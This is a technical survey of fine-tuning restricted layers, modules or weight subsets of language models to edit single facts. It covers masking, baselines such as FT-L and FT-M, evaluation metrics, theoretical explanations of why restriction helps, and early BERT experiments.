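# Fine-tuning only chosen layers, modules or sparse weight subsets to edit facts in language models

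## What is trained, what is frozen, and how an edit is scored

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of what it learned is wrong or goes out of date. Model editing tries to change a single fact in a finished model without training a new one or disturbing the rest. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more, this time on the new fact. An editor can let every weight change, which is full fine-tuning, or freeze most of them and train only one layer, one module inside a layer, or a scattered selection of individual weights. Researchers agree that this choice affects whether the model learns the new fact, whether it still gives that fact when the prompt is reworded, and how much else in the model changes, but they disagree about why.

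Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the true answer is Ankara, and the edit is meant to make the model answer Glasgow. The new fact is deliberately false, so no model should have learned it from its original training data. If an edited model answers Glasgow, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

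### The parts of a layer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running representation of each one. This is a vector, 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. It passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The module has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, the value matrix determines what information to take from it, and the output matrix writes the result into the running representation.

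The term $m$ comes from the MLP module, which works on each token separately. Llama 3 uses a variant with the name SwiGLU, as *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists, and that gives it three matrices:

$$m = W_{down}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the running representation after normalization, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up-projection and the gate-projection each expand the vector from 4,096 to 14,336 entries. The down-projection reduces it to 4,096 entries, and the result is added to the running representation. Older models such as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J have only an up-projection and a down-projection, with no gate.

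The wide vector that enters the down-projection is called the key, though it is unrelated to the key matrix in attention. Similar inputs tend to have similar keys. Meng and colleagues treat the down-projection as a memory in which a key for "Gazi University" retrieves what the model associates with the university. Researchers have trained that matrix in much of the editing work since then.

The sizes follow from the configuration in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024): 32 layers, width 4,096, MLP width 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. Each MLP matrix has 4,096 × 14,336 = 58,720,256 weights. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the same number for single-layer fine-tuning of one of its models. In attention, the query and output matrices are 4,096 × 4,096. The key and value matrices are a quarter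 of that size because groups of four heads share one set of keys and values. The model also has two tables of 128,256 × 4,096 weights, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them, with dimensions taken from the Llama-3.1-8B settings in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). These tables bring the total to about 8.03 billion weights.

| Weights left trainable in Llama-3-8B | Number | Share of the model |
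|---|---|---|
| One attention module | 41.9 million | 0.5% |
| One down-projection | 58.7 million | 0.7% |
| One whole MLP module | 176.2 million | 2.2% |
| One whole layer | 218.1 million | 2.7% |
| All weights | 8.03 billion | 100% |

In this model, an entire attention module is smaller than a single MLP matrix, and a whole MLP is more than four times the size of the attention module. Any experiment that compares training attention with training the MLP therefore varies the number of trainable weights as well as the type of module.

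### Fine-tuning under a mask

Restricted fine-tuning is ordinary gradient descent with one addition. A mask $M$ holds a 1 for every weight in the chosen set, the tuning location, and a 0 for every other weight. If $u_i$ is the step that the optimizer would take on weight $i$, the rule is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - M_i\,u_i$$

A mask of all ones gives full fine-tuning. The most common restriction sets ones only for the weights of a single matrix, and a sparse edit sets them for a few thousand scattered weights.

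1. Write the edit as training text, the prompt followed by "Glasgow". Some researchers append an end-of-sequence token so that the model also learns to stop there.
2. Choose the tuning location and fix the mask.
3. Run the whole model on the text and compute the loss, usually the negative log-probability of the new answer given the prompt.
4. Send the error signal back through the network, and work out the optimizer's step.
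5. Multiply that step by the mask and apply it.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the loss falls below a threshold or the step limit runs out.

*Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a typical recipe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It makes one edit at a time by training one down-projection, about two-thirds of the way up the model's layers, for at most 25 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

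The frozen weights still affect the update. Every layer runs in step 3, and in step 4 the error signal passes back through the frozen layers above the trained one. Training layer 5 (counting from 0) therefore adjusts its weights to suit how layers 6 to 31 process its output.

For a down-projection the effect of one step is simple enough to write out. Let $k_t$ be the key at token $t$ of the training text, and $\delta_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output there. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\sum_t \delta_t k_t^{\top}$. On some other prompt, at a token with key $k'$, the output of that MLP then shifts by

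$$-\eta\sum_t \delta_t\,(k_t \cdot k')$$

A key at right angles to all the trained keys leaves the output as it was, and a key close to one of them lets most of the change through. This is how an edit can reach a paraphrase, and also how it can spill over onto a different university. (The formula is only approximate in practice. Adam, the optimizer that Meng and colleagues use, rescales the step weight by weight, and repeated steps alter $\delta$.)

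Locate-then-edit methods change some of the same matrices in a different way. Meng and colleagues' editor, ROME, picks one down-projection matrix, finds the output it should give for the subject's key, and computes the new matrix with a closed-form formula. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the update over several layers. Neither method trains the matrix itself by gradient descent, so a result about where ROME works best may not hold for fine-tuning.

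### Reliability and paraphrase generalization

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt that the editor trained it on. Papers also call it efficacy, edit success or rewrite score, and the names hide real differences. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, count an edit as reliable if the new answer is the model's top prediction. Meng and colleagues ask only that Glasgow be more probable than Ankara. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measure how much of the possible gain in probability the edit achieved:

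$$\frac{p_{after}(\text{Glasgow}) - p_{before}(\text{Glasgow})}{1 - p_{before}(\text{Glasgow})}$$

Suppose an edit raises the probability of Glasgow from 0.1% to 2%, while Ankara drops to 1% and a third city is the most likely answer. The edit passes Meng's test, fails Yao's, and scores about 0.02 on Hase's scale.

Paraphrase generalization applies the same tests to rewordings of the prompt, here "Gazi University is headquartered in". This distinguishes a model that has learned the new fact from one that has only learned to complete one string of words.

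Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for editing, with 21,919 false facts like the Gazi University one. Each comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighboring subjects. The other, zsRE, began as a question-answering set for relation extraction. One record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958, and includes one rewording and one unrelated question. Meng and colleagues describe all zsRE records as true facts, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, describe the answers as counterfactual replacements. The difference matters a little because a model may already give a true answer before editing.

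CounterFact's paraphrases are odder than the Gazi University example. Hase and colleagues note that they deliberately include unrelated text before the reworded prompt. In one example from Yang and colleagues, "Andrey Tcheboharev (9.) What sport does Dave Winfield play? They play", the question itself is unchanged. The score therefore partly measures how well an edit withstands irrelevant text, and training can target that directly. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one down-projection of Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact edits, paraphrase generalization was 11.8%. Adding five copies of each prompt with random text in front raised it to 44.9%, while reliability stayed at 99.7%. A low paraphrase score on CounterFact is therefore weak evidence that an edit fails under ordinary rewording.

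### Specificity and capability

Specificity, or locality, measures how well an edit leaves answers about other facts unchanged. CounterFact tests this on neighbors, which are subjects that share the edited subject's old answer. For example, an edit that changes Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow should not affect TRT Haber, a Turkish news channel also based in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because they lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, where spillover is most likely. The edit passes if Ankara remains more probable than Glasgow for TRT Haber. Unedited GPT-2 XL meets this test on only 78.1% of neighbor prompts, which is the realistic ceiling for edits to that model.

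The zsRE specificity test is much easier to pass because its second question comes from anywhere in the dataset. For example, the Panzer 58 record asks when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. A good score is therefore very weak evidence that an edit left neighbors intact. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL without limiting the size of the change, specificity fell from 24.2 to 23.2 on zsRE, but from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact.

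Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object to both tests. They consider the CounterFact comparison too lenient. An edit would still pass if the probability of Ankara for TRT Haber fell from 60% to 5%, as long as Glasgow stayed at 1%. For zsRE, they put 2,000 specificity questions to unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that its answer agreed with the dataset's on only about a third. The standard token-by-token score was 40.6% on those questions and still 37.6% on the rest, where the model did not know the expected answer. Since the score barely depends on whether the model knows the answer, it can hardly detect moderate damage from an edit. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit instead, without using a reference answer.

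Some studies report capability, the edited model's score on general benchmarks, instead of specificity. Yang and colleagues average five benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 57.3. Capability scores are good for detecting general breakdown in a model, but they barely detect the neighbor problem, because a model that wrongly places every institution in Ankara in Glasgow could still solve math problems as well as before.

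### Teacher forcing

All these scores also depend on whether the evaluator uses teacher forcing or free generation. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer up to each token and checks whether it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", a model that gets the first word wrong still receives "Massachusetts" and then easily completes the rest, whatever the question was. In free generation, the model has to continue from its own wrong word.

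*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of leniency inflates scores. Across several editors and three models, average reliability on zsRE fell from 95.6% under the customary evaluation to 43.8% under a realistic one, and on CounterFact from 96.5% to 55.7%. The realistic evaluation adds task instructions to the prompt, lets the model generate freely instead of using teacher forcing, lets the output end naturally instead of cutting it to the length of the right answer, and has a second language model judge the result. The instructions alone lowered most editors' scores only slightly (ROME went from 98.5% to 93.0% on Llama-3-8B), and the paper attributes most of the inflation to teacher forcing and the cut-off. Percentages from studies that score edits differently are not directly comparable, even when the metric has the same name.

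### The usual baselines, FT-L and FT-M

Two forms of restricted fine-tuning are common baselines in editing papers. One of them, FT-L, goes back to *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), which fine-tuned single transformer blocks under a limit on how far any weight could move. Meng and colleagues implement the limit by clamping the weights that the mask allows to change. After each step, any weight that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ is reset to the nearest edge of the allowed range. They set $\epsilon$ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT-2 XL and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-J.

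The layer trained in FT-L varies between papers. Meng and colleagues trained layer 0 because it did best among the alternatives they tried. Yao and colleagues use the name for fine-tuning at the layer that ROME edits, which is identified by causal tracing. This method estimates which internal states carry a fact by restoring them group by group in a run on a corrupted prompt. Later papers mostly follow Yao and colleagues' usage.

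FT-L also has an unusual loss. According to Yang and colleagues, it trains only on the last token of the answer, which for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" would be the end of "Technology". *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) instead describes it as raising the probability of all the answer's tokens from a single prediction. Under either description, the model is never trained to produce a longer answer one token at a time.

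FT-M trains in the same place as FT-L but uses the ordinary loss over every token of the answer. The M stands for masking, because the prompt is masked out of the loss. This mask is unrelated to the mask over weights. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) credits the idea to Damien de Mijolla. The loss is the main difference between the two baselines, so when FT-L has near-zero reliability compared with FT-M, as it often does, that is not evidence that the layer was a bad one to train.

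## Three explanations of why restriction might help

Much of the reasoning about where to train a model starts from the idea that an MLP module works as a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, developed this idea for the older module with two matrices. Each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text. The stronger the response, the more of a matching vector from the second matrix the module adds to its output. They examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 rows of the first matrix, graduate students read the 25 text fragments that triggered each row most strongly and looked for shared patterns. They found at least one for every row. One row responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text about television shows.

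The same experiments suggest that a fact is not stored in a single row. A typical fragment activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 rows in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the module's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single vector in its sum.

Geva and colleagues use "key" for a row of the first matrix. Here it still means the whole vector that enters the down-projection, as it does in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Meng and colleagues treat the down-projection $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the outputs they should produce, then $W$ is the matrix that brings $WK$ as close as possible to $V$. Storing a fact then means mapping one direction in the space of keys to the right output, which involves the whole matrix.

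### What a gradient step does to other prompts

The earlier formula for how an edit spreads to other prompts follows directly from this view. Each output of the matrix is a weighted sum of the key's entries, $m_i = \sum_j W_{ij}k_j$, so a small increase in the weight $W_{ij}$ raises $m_i$ by $k_j$ times as much and leaves the other outputs alone. The gradient for that weight is therefore $\delta_i k_j$, where $\delta$ is again the gradient with respect to the module's output. After one step on a single token with key $k$, at learning rate $\eta$, the output for another prompt with key $k'$ is

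$$W_{new}k' = Wk' - \eta\,(k \cdot k')\,\delta$$

The step moves every prompt along the same line, and the dot product of the two keys determines how far.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) uses algebra from 1964 to show that the same decomposition applies to a whole training run. After gradient descent, a linear layer's weight matrix equals its starting matrix plus a sum of products of an error signal and an input, one for each input at each step.

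The weight update is especially simple when one down-projection is the only trainable matrix. Everything below it stays frozen, so each token of the edit text has the same key at every step, and only $\delta$, the gradient at the matrix's output, changes. Under plain gradient descent, an edit text of ten tokens can therefore change the matrix's output along at most ten directions of key space, out of 14,336 in Llama-3-8B.

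### A toy case

An example with made-up numbers shows the consequence. Suppose all keys have length 1, so that the dot product is the cosine similarity. The edit prompt about Gazi University has similarity 0.9 with a paraphrase, 0.6 with a prompt about a neighboring subject such as TRT Haber, and 0.1 with an unrelated prompt. Suppose the model answers Glasgow to any prompt once the output for that prompt has moved by one unit. Training for longer moves the output for the edit prompt further.

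| Push at the edit prompt | Shift at the paraphrase (0.9) | Shift at the neighbor (0.6) | Shift at the unrelated prompt (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90, old answer remains | 0.60, unchanged | 0.10, unchanged |
| 1.4 | 1.26, new answer | 0.84, unchanged | 0.14, unchanged |
| 2.0 | 1.80, new answer | 1.20, wrongly changed | 0.20, unchanged |

With a push of 1.0, the model learns only the exact prompt. At 1.4 the edit works as intended, but at 2.0 it also moves the neighbor, TRT Haber, to Glasgow. The useful range is from 1/0.9 (about 1.11) to 1/0.6 (about 1.67). A harder push helps the paraphrase but also brings the neighbor closer to switching, so paraphrase generalization trades off against specificity.

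Two of Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning baselines on GPT-J show this kind of trade-off. Fine-tuning one layer without a limit on the weights gave 96.6% paraphrase generalization on CounterFact but only 10.3% specificity. With the clamp from FT-L, generalization fell to 47.9% and specificity rose to 78.6%. Reliability was above 99% in both cases.

### Why the balance can differ by layer

Training a different layer changes the keys, which can widen the useful range or eliminate it. If the paraphrase had similarity 0.7 and the neighbor 0.65, the push would have to be between 1.43 and 1.54. If the neighbor were more similar than the paraphrase, no push would work.

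Work by Geva and colleagues gives reason to expect such differences. In the lower nine layers of the model they studied, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word, while the upper seven layers responded more to topic. Keys that depend on exact words may differ clearly between two universities, but also between two wordings of the same question. Keys that depend on topic may be similar in both cases.

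No attention module follows the last layer, so its MLP can influence the answer only at the token right before the answer. In "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", that token is "in", and a good last-layer edit needs a key at "in" that differs clearly from one subject to the next. In a middle layer, the edit can act at "University", and later attention modules carry the change forward. The key at "University" does not depend on the words after it, so a paraphrase that changes only those words leaves the key unchanged.

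Measurements on real models only partly match the toy numbers. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) compared subject keys in two layers about a third of the way up Qwen2.5-14B and found an average cosine near zero for distinct subjects. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the average was around 0.5 for very similar subjects, and closed-form edits about the iPhone 16 also affected outputs about the iPhone 11. An edit may therefore affect most subjects less than it affected the toy neighbor, with the damage concentrated on a few closely related subjects.

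Paraphrases are harder to separate from neighbors at other tokens. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) measured keys at the last token of the relation and found an average similarity of 0.54 for neighbors (prompts that test other subjects) and 0.39 for paraphrases. With these similarities, the neighbors in the toy case switch at a push of 1.85, but the paraphrases switch only at 2.56.

Results about key similarity from closed-form editing may not carry over to fine-tuning, because ROME compares keys differently. A ROME edit at key $k$ affects a prompt with key $k'$ in proportion to $k^{\top}C^{-1}k'$, where $C$ records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Directions that vary a lot in ordinary text therefore count for less. Two prompts could interfere strongly under fine-tuning and hardly at all under ROME, or the reverse. For example, orthogonal keys do not interfere under plain gradient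 descent, but they can under ROME, because $k^{\top}C^{-1}k'$ need not be zero when $k \cdot k'$ is. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) uses a similar "whitened" similarity measure. It finds that similarity drops sharply when the subject is reworded and ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 when long text precedes the subject. It also finds that the key for Michael Jordan is very similar to the key for a piece of text about Kobe. For a series of closed-form edits, *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives that interference vanishes when a term measuring the overlap between the representations of different facts is zero.

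### Where the calculation stops being reliable

The formula is exact for the output of one matrix under plain gradient descent, but much less exact for the model's answer, because the shift then passes through later nonlinear layers. The same shift might change the answer to one prompt but not to another. Real keys also differ in length, and at the same angle the output shifts more for a long key than for a short one.

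Adam also changes the comparison, because its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. With one token of training text, the shift at $k'$ is proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(k) \cdot k'$ instead of $k \cdot k'$, so tiny entries of the trained key count as much as large ones.

The edit text also has more than one token. The key at "is in" may resemble the keys of thousands of other prompts, so changing the matrix's output for that key would also change its output for those prompts.

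When more than one matrix is trained, the keys also change. Training the up-projection changes the keys in its own module, and training several layers changes the keys in the later ones. The result from Irie and colleagues applies to any linear layer, including the four matrices in attention. But changing the query or key matrix alters which tokens the model takes information from, and the dot-product formula for a single matrix does not describe the effects that follow.

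### Three senses of capacity

"Capacity" can mean the number of free weights, which is 58.7 million for one down-projection of Llama-3-8B and 8.03 billion for the whole model. It can also mean the number of keys that a matrix can map exactly, or how far its weights may move. An edit can reach one of these limits while still far from the others.

**Exact mappings.** A single matrix has ample room for one fact. A matrix can map a set of keys to any outputs only if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If each key has 14,336 entries, at most 14,336 keys can be independent. One fact needs one key, at least if the edit acts at a single token. An edit can give the key for Gazi University any output without changing the outputs for 14,335 other keys, as long as all 14,336 are independent.

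It cannot protect every key, though. Ordinary text produces far more than 14,336 different keys, and once the protected keys span the whole space, any change to the matrix changes the output for at least one of them.

Extra weights in the matrix don't help when two facts share a key, a problem *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls key collision. MEMIT derives the key from the subject alone, so two new facts about one university require the matrix to map one key to two different outputs. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) edited pairs of facts in GPT-J with MEMIT. When both facts were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. Fine-tuning should have less of this problem because it also trains at the tokens after the subject, where the keys can reflect the relation.

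**Distance.** A limit on how far each weight may move, such as the clamp in FT-L, often still permits a large change in a matrix's output, because many small changes add up. Suppose each weight in a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix, as in Llama-3-8B, may move by at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. If a key of length 1 is spread evenly over its 14,336 entries, each of the 4,096 output entries can shift by 0.06, so the output vector can shift by a total length of 3.8. The possible shift is much smaller if the key is concentrated on a few entries.

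A language model answers correctly whenever the right token gets the highest score, even if its output vector is not exact. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that, under this criterion, a $d \times d$ matrix can hold about $d^2$ associations, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the input and answer vectors point in random directions. If the inputs must be at right angles to each other, it can hold only $d$, because a $d$-dimensional space has no room for more such vectors. Overlap between inputs, or keys, therefore lets a matrix hold more facts, but it also lets an edit to one fact affect others.

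Their construction adds up one product per association, which is what a single gradient step on a simple loss produces. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculate the limit for the best possible matrix. The largest number of associations $p$ satisfies

$$p \log p = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, this gives about 630,000. The best matrix reaches this number by making each correct score slightly higher than the strongest competing score, while the simple sum produces scores that vary widely.

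Neither result establishes how many edits a real model can take, because real keys are not random, a down-projection is not square, and it does more than store the new facts. The results show that 14,336 is not a limit on the number of correct answers, so the 100,000 edits that Yang and colleagues report for restricted fine-tuning do not conflict with that figure.

### Fewer weights compared with shorter moves

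Training one layer and limiting how far all the weights may move are different kinds of restriction. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* notes that the models reachable by training one layer are not a subset of those reachable by full fine-tuning under a suitable bound. They would be a subset if both methods used the same bound, since full fine-tuning could leave the other layers unchanged, but researchers pick the bound separately for each method.

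Imagine a model with two weights. If both may move by at most 1, the reachable models form a square. If only the first weight may move, a bound of 3 might be safe, and the reachable models form a line that sticks out of the square on both sides. In the same way, full fine-tuning under a tight bound cannot reproduce a large change to one layer. (With the same bound for both methods, the one-layer models would all lie inside the larger set.)

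It is tempting to think that fewer trainable weights must do less damage. A short calculation shows that this does not follow. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the edit's loss on the trainable weights $S$, and $h_S$ the gradient of the loss on some other prompt. To lower the edit's loss by a small amount $\Delta$, gradient descent needs a learning rate of $\Delta/\lVert g_S\rVert^2$. The loss on the other prompt then changes by

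$$-\Delta\,\frac{g_S \cdot h_S}{\lVert g_S\rVert^2}$$

Now let $S$ be a random tenth of all the weights. The numerator and denominator both shrink to about a tenth of their previous values, so the ratio stays roughly the same. Fewer weights change, but each has to move further to teach the model the same fact. To first order, a random subset should therefore do about as much damage as full fine-tuning if training continues until the model learns the fact.

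A small set does less damage only if the run stops early or hits a clamp, the larger changes of a long run behave differently from the small ones in the estimate, or the two gradients overlap less in that set than in the model as a whole. In the last case, the choice of weights matters as well as their number.

### What each explanation predicts

According to the localization explanation, restriction works because the trained weights are the ones that store the fact. Hase and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that knowing which weights store Ankara should help in replacing it with Glasgow. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that facts are stored in the MLP modules of the middle layers and retrieved when those modules process the last token of the subject.

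According to the capacity explanation, changing fewer weights, or changing them by less, can do less damage wherever those weights are in the model. The same restriction should also limit how much the model can learn. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* gives the small capacity of a single layer as the likely reason its one-layer results got worse as the number of facts grew.

Under the position explanation, some depths or modules are better places to edit every fact, for example because their keys separate subjects well and enough attention modules follow to carry the change forward. The old answer may be stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another, and state their hypothesis as follows: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

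Meng and colleagues are closer to this view than their title suggests, since they conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Nichani and colleagues add a theoretical reason to doubt that facts must be stored in a particular place. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store an entire set of artificial facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, if it has enough weights of that kind.

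| Test | Localization | Capacity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a layer separately for each fact | The best layer varies from fact to fact and matches where the model stores that fact | No layer has an advantage over another of the same size | The same few layers are best for nearly all facts |
| Random subsets of the same size | Clearly worse than the weights that store the fact | About as good as any selected subset | As good if they come from the same layers and modules, worse if they come from all over the model |
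| Average results, layer by layer | A peak where most facts are stored | A flat line, if size and allowed movement are equal | A peak or slope that need not match where facts are stored |
| Growing numbers of facts | One layer misses more and more of the facts stored elsewhere | Small sets run out of room first, larger sets later | Good layers keep their lead until they run out of room |

The average curve is weak evidence for localization, because a peak in the middle layers fits the position explanation just as well. Choosing a layer for each fact is a better test. If knowing where a fact is stored doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it, beyond knowing how well edits to each layer work on average, then localization doesn't explain why restriction helps.

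Random subsets should also match the selected subset in depth and module type, or those differences could be mistaken for differences in what the weights store. Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the selection picks the weights with the largest gradients on the edit. Those weights make $\lVert g_S\rVert$ large, so they need to move less than random weights to produce the new answer, and they would do better in the comparison even if they had never stored the old fact.

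The three explanations can all be partly true. Pretraining also uses gradient descent, so a layer where fine-tuning can easily store a fact may also be where pretraining stored many facts. Limiting how much that layer can change could then further reduce the damage from editing. In that case, editing a middle layer would work better on average than editing other layers, a random subset of its weights might do nearly as well as a selected one, and the layer would still run out of capacity as edits accumulated.

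## Early experiments on single layers of BERT and GPT-2

Fine-tuning a single layer became a standard editing baseline through two papers. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues introduced it in late 2020 in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, mainly on BERT. A little over a year later, Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to compare it with ROME. Neither paper chose the fine-tuned layer based on where ROME edits, although many later papers describe the baseline that way.

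### Changing 32 facts in BERT

BERT processes a whole sentence at once and predicts a hidden word. BERT Base has 12 layers and 110 million weights. Zhu and colleagues edited facts from zsRE and from T-REx, a dataset that pairs triples with Wikipedia sentences. Their version of T-REx has 34,039 facts in 41 relations, all with answers one token long. One fact is that the dancer Natalie Lowe was born in Sydney. To change it, they replaced Sydney with another person's birthplace, such as London, in every training sentence about that fact. After training, they tested whether the model filled in the new birthplace in a different sentence, "Natalie Lowe was born in ___".

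Because the test wording differs from the training text, accuracy on the modified facts is closer to a measure of paraphrase generalization than of reliability. But the test is easier than in most later work, because BERT was trained on many wordings of each new fact. The run on 512 facts used 112 batches of 128 sentences per pass, or about 28 sentences per fact. Accuracy on unmodified facts is measured on the rest of the dataset, so it is a form of specificity that does not focus on facts closely related to the modified ones.

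In most runs, Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned all of BERT on the original facts, which raised its accuracy from 28.85% to 50.50%. They then trained it on the modified facts, all of them together, and compared training only layer 0, only layer 5, only layer 11 and every layer. Training a layer here means training its attention and MLP weights together. With 32 modified facts and no limit on how far the weights could move, the single layers gave these results:

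| Layer trained | Pretrained BERT: modified facts | Pretrained BERT: other facts | Fine-tuned on T-REx first: modified facts | Fine-tuned on T-REx first: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.85% | – | 50.50% |
| 0 | 75.00% | 0.30% | 77.50% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 66.25% | 0.83% | 77.50% | 15.09% |
| 11 | 67.50% | 0.49% | 82.50% | 1.12% |

Freezing eleven of the twelve layers did not prevent forgetting. In five of the six cases, the model lost nearly all its other knowledge of the dataset, and in the sixth it lost more than two-thirds. This fits the earlier calculation that training fewer weights does not by itself reduce the damage.

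The differences on modified facts are less certain. Each of the 32 facts is worth about three points, so layer 11's five-point lead amounts to one or two facts, and the standard errors over five runs are between one and three points. The baseline is also above zero, since a BERT with random weights reached about 20% after the same training, presumably by learning which new answers went with which relation.

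### What a limit on weight changes added

The remedy was a clamp on every trainable weight, the same device that FT-L later used. For layer 0 of the pretrained model, Zhu and colleagues give results at three settings, and the unlimited run from the table above completes the series:

| Largest change allowed per weight | Modified facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
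| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| No limit | 75.00% | 0.30% |

Between the last two rows, the model learns about one more fact out of 32 and loses almost all the others.

For their main results, Zhu and colleagues chose the limit that gave the highest average of the accuracies on modified and unmodified facts. In BERT-Base, first fine-tuned on T-REx, the last layer (layer 11) did best, with 77.84% on the modified facts and 43.40% on the others. Accuracy on the unmodified facts fell by about 7 points, compared with 49 for the same layer without a limit. The last layer was also the best of the 24 in BERT-Large, with 72.80% on the modified facts and 44.70% on the others.

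The paper's summary of best results gives the wrong average for layer 0 of the pretrained BERT-Base. It prints 47.47%, but the two accuracies, 71.25% and 17.69%, average 44.47%. The other six averages match their rows, and the correction does not change the ranking. The paper is also inconsistent about BERT-Large, which is harder to correct. The text says that BERT-Large can reach 77.5% on modified facts while losing less than 4 points on the rest. That run would average more than 62%, but the summary lists BERT-Large's best average as 58.75%.

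Zhu and colleagues also report that, when both were done under a limit, training one well-chosen layer worked better than training all of BERT. A smaller experiment in the same paper complicates the idea that training fewer weights does less damage. It used FaE, a BERT-style model with an added memory of explicit triples, and again modified 32 facts.

| Weights trained in FaE | Modified facts | Loss on other facts |
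|---|---|---|
| Only those outside the transformer layers | 75.00% | 3.00 points |
| Those plus layer 3 | 78.12% | 15.16 points |
| Those plus layer 7 | 81.25% | 19.32 points |
| All | 75.00% | 7.01 points |

Training all the weights did less damage than training one transformer layer along with the weights outside the layers. The comparison is inexact because the limits on how far weights could move varied, and the models in the two middle rows also learned one or two more facts. Still, the number of trainable weights did not determine the damage here.

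De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) argued in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that limiting weight changes does not directly protect the model's answers, because a tiny change in the weights can change the output for many inputs. They also objected that choosing which weights to train took extra work. They instead trained a second network to compute the weight changes for each edit, with a penalty for altering the model's other outputs. Its changes were concentrated in a few components, although nothing in the training encouraged this, and these were not the components with the largest gradients.

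### The best layer changed with the number of facts

Layer 11 lost its lead when Zhu and colleagues modified more facts. These are the results for 512 facts, with the same starting model and a limit on weight changes:

| Layer trained | Modified facts | Other facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.85% | 21.06% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 71.09% | 16.19% | 43.6% |
| 11 | 69.86% | 14.71% | 42.3% |

The best layer also moved from last to first in BERT-Large, and in BERT-Base on zsRE, where the experiments went up to 2,048 facts. The starting model also affected which layer was best. Without the preliminary fine-tuning on T-REx, layer 0 was already the best for 32 facts.

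Performance fell as the number of modified facts grew, mostly on the unmodified ones. For layer 11, accuracy on unmodified facts fell from 43.40% with 32 modified facts to 14.71% with 512. Zhu and colleagues believe a single layer has too little capacity for so many changes.

If capacity means the number of weights, it seems unlikely to explain the decline, since one layer of BERT-Base has about 7.1 million weights, or nearly 14,000 for each of the 512 facts. The limit on how far the weights can move could be the tighter constraint, since learning more facts may require larger changes to the same weights. Interference could also cause the decline, because each new fact adds training sentences whose keys overlap with those of other facts.

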